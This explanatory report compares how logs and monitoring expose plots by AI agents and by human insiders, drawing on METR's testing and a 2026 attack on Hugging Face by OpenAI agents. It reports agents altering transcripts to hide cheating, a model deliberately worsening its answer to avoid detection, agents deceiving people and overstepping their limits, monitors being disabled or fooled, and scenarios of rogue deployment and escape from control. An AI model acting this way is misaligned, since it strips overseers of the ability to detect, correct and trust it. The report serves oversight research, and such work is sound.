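Inquiries are also prone to hindsight, because investigators who know who was guilty can pick out the few searches, alerts or complaints that mattered. An FBI auditor in 1999 would have had to look through searches by the entire workforce. The commission's claim that any one of Hanssen's searches might have alerted an auditor is hard to test without knowing how many odd searches honest employees made.

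Four of the five cases were plots, and only Kerviel's ended because of a routine check of records. Plots that routine checks stop quickly are the least likely to lead to an inquiry, so one in four is not a reliable estimate of how often these checks succeed.

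## Whether logging exposes AI plots more than human ones

The argument that logs expose AI plots more reliably than human ones has five premises:

1. The company records the actions that make up the plot, and ideally the planning behind them.
2. A person or a program examines the records.
3. The examination recognises the harm.
4. Recognition comes before the harm is irreversible.
5. Human plotters face weaker scrutiny on these points.

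Premise 5 can fail even if AI plots are much better recorded, because people also expose human plots in ways that don't depend on records. Suppose, using invented figures, that records expose 30% of AI plots in time and 10% of human ones, while informants, suspicious colleagues and other sources expose 5% of AI plots and 40% of human ones. If the two routes work independently, about 34% of AI plots and 46% of human ones come to light in time.

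### Plans in writing

An AI agent usually can't make a complicated plan without writing it down, whereas a human conspirator can. METR found that the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that the models' design made it impossible for them to carry out long chains of dependent steps without it. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training might teach a model to write misleading reasoning.

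Some of the best evidence for the value of recorded plans comes from a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. Acting as a misaligned AI, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But he planned in private notes, and METR judges that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read them. A human plotter can keep plans private in this way, but an agent could not if it had to work out the same attack in its transcript.

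The advantage disappears if the company doesn't record the agent's reasoning or no monitor reads it. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to disable its own monitoring. An agent also needs little written planning to seize an obvious opportunity. And a monitor may accept the reasoning it reads, as Anthropic's did when Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation.

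Keeping agents apart is also hard. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 were running in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. But they had to communicate through OpenAI's own systems, so investigators could later read most of what they wrote. Investigators rarely get such a record when human conspirators meet in private.

### More records than attention

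*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* argued in 2024 that having trusted people review every action could be too costly to be practical.

Log volumes have grown enormously since then. Pistillo and colleagues describe a mathematics project in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One person working full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them.

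Programs can scan nearly all of an AI agent's record, and they can now scan records of human activity as well. The FBI left a quarter of its audio from 2006 to 2008 unheard because linguists had to listen to it. Martin and Mercer suggest using AI to search event and access logs for signs of human insiders, and even a simple program could have found an FBI agent who kept looking up his own name. Automated scanning therefore exposes both kinds of plotter. But an AI agent's record can include its reasoning and covers nearly everything it does, while much of a spy's work happens away from the office computer.

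Agents also have more activity in which to hide a plot, as Redwood Research noted in its comparison with spies. A scheming AI could spread the damage over many small failures that each look like a mistake.

### Recognising what an agent is doing

METR has tested how well one model can detect covert behaviour in another. It gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one and asked a monitor model to flag any agent pursuing both. It also measured how much it helped to show the monitor the agent's reasoning. Detection varied with the relative strength of the two models, so a monitor's past success is weak evidence about how it will do against a more capable agent.

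Martin and Mercer say an AI insider might be harder to recognise than a human one because it works faster, its training data may include every known insider case, and people may find its behaviour too strange to interpret. So far, however, agents seem poor at deception that requires planning. METR's embedded tester listed 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours adds that an agent under investigation would need its transcripts, command histories, cloud records and login credentials all to support the same story, since a single inconsistency could expose it.

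Logging helps less when an AI agent does harm through its advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway. But an agent that steers a research decision this way needs no stolen password or suspicious command, so its credentials and cloud records would look normal.

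Monitors that share the agent's errors or goals are a more serious problem than corrupt human reviewers. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. At 10%, two reviewers picked at random would both be spies about 1% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of a scheming model, adding a second one may not help at all. A company can test for this by showing the monitor examples of misconduct by its own model and checking whether it flags them. 80,000 Hours reports that companies don't yet do this at scale.

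An AI is much easier to investigate than a person, but only once someone has a reason to suspect it. The company can restart a run from any saved point, change the evidence and see what the model does, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can also run many versions of a sting operation, because the model doesn't remember the earlier ones, whereas a human spy who sees through one sting will be careful from then on. However, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it less reassuring when a test finds nothing wrong.

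### Days of discovery and hours of harm

David Rein, METR's embedded tester, thought Anthropic's monitoring was unlikely to catch any given harmful action by a deeply misaligned Claude. But he estimated that the company would catch such a model within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve much. By contrast, human plotters such as Robert Hanssen and Bernard Madoff went undetected for many years.

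Measuring plots in calendar time makes AI plots seem to be exposed sooner than they are, because agents work fast and in large numbers. If 1,000 copies of a model plotted for eight days, they would put in 8,000 agent-days, about the number of days between Hanssen's first espionage and his arrest. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face case needed only four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked across the whole cybersecurity test.

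Suppose an agent completes its harm in four hours, and a person is certain to read the transcript at some random moment in the following week. The person would get there in time only about 2.4% of the time. As an example of harm that might need only a short series of actions, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes an agent copying out the weights of a model that can help develop biological weapons. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.)

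Companies can slow down the worst actions without reading any logs. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights as of May 2026. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known protection of this kind. Such a rule forces an agent to deceive another person or break another system, which takes time and leaves more evidence.

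Logs can also help staff undo harm. Rein expected that a misaligned agent might plant some vulnerabilities before the company caught it, but that staff would find and undo most of them. To do that, they would need a reliable record of what the agent had changed.

### What human plotters face

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government oversees people with access to its secrets. The government judges them against common guidelines before granting access, vets them continuously afterwards, and monitors what they do on classified networks. Most of the rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover the AI models that now work on the same networks. The memorandum concludes that AI models may pose a higher risk than people on these networks, at least until the rules change. But it concerns government deployments, and AI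 companies may watch their agents more closely than their staff.

Vetting can also examine a person's whole life, including debts, travel and associates. The cash that Hanssen's wife found was a warning of this kind, although the FBI ignored it. An AI model has no bank account to examine. Its training history is a rough substitute, but nobody yet knows how to infer a model's loyalties from it.

Human conspirators also have to trust one another. If each of 100 conspirators independently has a 1% chance of informing the authorities, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same choice, so adding more of them to a plot raises the risk of exposure by less. But they don't always agree. Of the 1,200 or so agents on OpenAI's message board, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that refused to take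 part because it considered another agent's conduct malicious. Refusing to join a plot doesn't expose it, though, and OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Companies could make informing easier by giving agents a channel for reporting other agents, like the confidential channels that organisations provide for employees.

Catching one scheming model may be more useful than catching one spy. After one spy is caught, others can continue, and the government behind them can deny everything. A company that catches a scheming model can study it further and restrict every copy. Redwood Research roughly guesses that there is an 80% chance of spies at an AI company and a 25% chance of scheming models, but thinks the models would be the greater concern if both were present.

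### Whether later discovery would deter an AI

A human embezzler who goes undetected today may still go to prison in ten years, so records can discourage a crime even if nobody reads them at the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents the economic theory of deterrence that the tax audits illustrated earlier. For instance, a system that answers questions might gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer or hiding its uncertainty, but would do so less if a checker caught it often enough.

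*Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies can dismiss human insiders or have them arrested, which stops them from trying again. It is less clear what would count as punishment for a deployed agent.

In the comments on *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, one reader argues that current agents have nothing to gain from behaving well and nothing to lose from behaving badly. Another replies that a company can stop using a model that performs poorly. Being dropped would matter to an agent only if it cared what happened after its run.

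Many of the agents that misbehaved in 2026 seem to have cared mainly about the task in front of them. Such an agent has reason to avoid being caught before its work is scored, but not afterwards. Some of OpenAI's agents believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating, so they tried to alter the transcripts. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained an answer key and then deliberately made its answer worse, because it reasoned that a perfect score might give it away. Both examples suggest that the prospect of detection can lead agents to hide their misconduct rather than stop it.

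An AI with long-term goals would have more to lose. If the company caught one copy, it could retrain or withdraw every copy, so a single failed attempt might end the model's chances of achieving those goals. That gives the AI a reason to hold back, but also a reason to wait until an attempt is likely to succeed.

An AI that expects to escape human control needs to fear only discovery before it succeeds. Suppose a plot has a 5% chance of being discovered before completion and, otherwise, a 60% chance of being discovered later. A human plotter who can be punished at either point faces a total risk of 62%, so a punishment about 0.6 times as large as the gain would cancel the plot's expected benefit. An AI that would be out of reach after succeeding faces only the 5% risk, so the punishment would have to be 19 times the gain. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly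 argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

Martin and Mercer propose deterring people rather than AIs. They would persuade hostile states and other outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public. This avoids the question of what would deter an AI, but it does nothing about an AI that acts for its own reasons. With such an AI, a company could try to make cooperation more attractive as well as misconduct riskier. The company would still have to know what the AI wanted, and the AI would have to believe the offer.

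### Whether the review rate is the wrong measure

People at AI companies read less than 0.01% of what agents do. A tiny review rate is enough to catch plots if a monitor reliably picks out the harmful transcripts, as in the earlier example, because people don't need to read the harmless ones. A company that read 10% of transcripts at random would miss about nine in ten of the harmful ones.

The objection is correct but incomplete. Pistillo and colleagues, who publicised the low review rates in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, don't propose the review rate as the standard either, preferring the planted-flaw tests and response times described earlier. But the review rate still limits how quickly staff can work through a surge of correct flags.

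But the objection then depends entirely on evidence that the monitor and the filters behind it work. To show that a tiny review rate is sufficient, a company would need to plant realistic attacks throughout its agent traffic, including the parts that no monitor scans, and count how many reach a person who recognises them in time. If it planted 29 independent attacks and caught them all, it could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of attacks like those. To be equally confident of catching at least 99%, it would need to catch 299 out of 299. Running that many tests is feasible, but making the attacks resemble what a capable AI would try is much harder, so the testers should know how the monitors work and try again after each repair.

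A company can also test its routine monitoring by checking whether it had already caught real incidents that came to light in some other way. Anthropic's monitoring had caught none of the four attacks on outside systems. Four independent misses would still be compatible with a system that catches up to about 53% of such attacks, but these weren't independent, because all four happened in tests from the same supplier, in a kind of traffic that Anthropic scanned very lightly. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents did better, flagging everything that employees had noticed, though employees may notice only the obvious cases. A tiny review rate could therefore be enough for some kinds of work at a company but far too low for others.

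### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it running.

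It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's later summary, agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours reports that the gaps the tester found at Anthropic might have let an agent run about one copy of an existing frontier model unobserved.

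METR had a fairly mundane motive in mind, which was to finish a hard task or appear to finish it. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to do this, and extra computing power would help them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It found that real monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and that agents could in principle disable or fool them.

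METR disclosed the limits of its access. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report. Even so, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. METR stands by its conclusions, but the omissions probably favoured the companies, which makes the finding that small deployments were possible somewhat more reliable than the finding that large ones were not.

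The Hugging Face attack four months later partly tested that second finding. It wasn't strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but hundreds of them cooperated for days on something nobody had authorised. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack at the time. This is compatible with METR's finding, which assumed that the company was actively investigating, because OpenAI's staff had the records but didn't yet know there was an attack to look for.

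METR had expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. An investigator of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.
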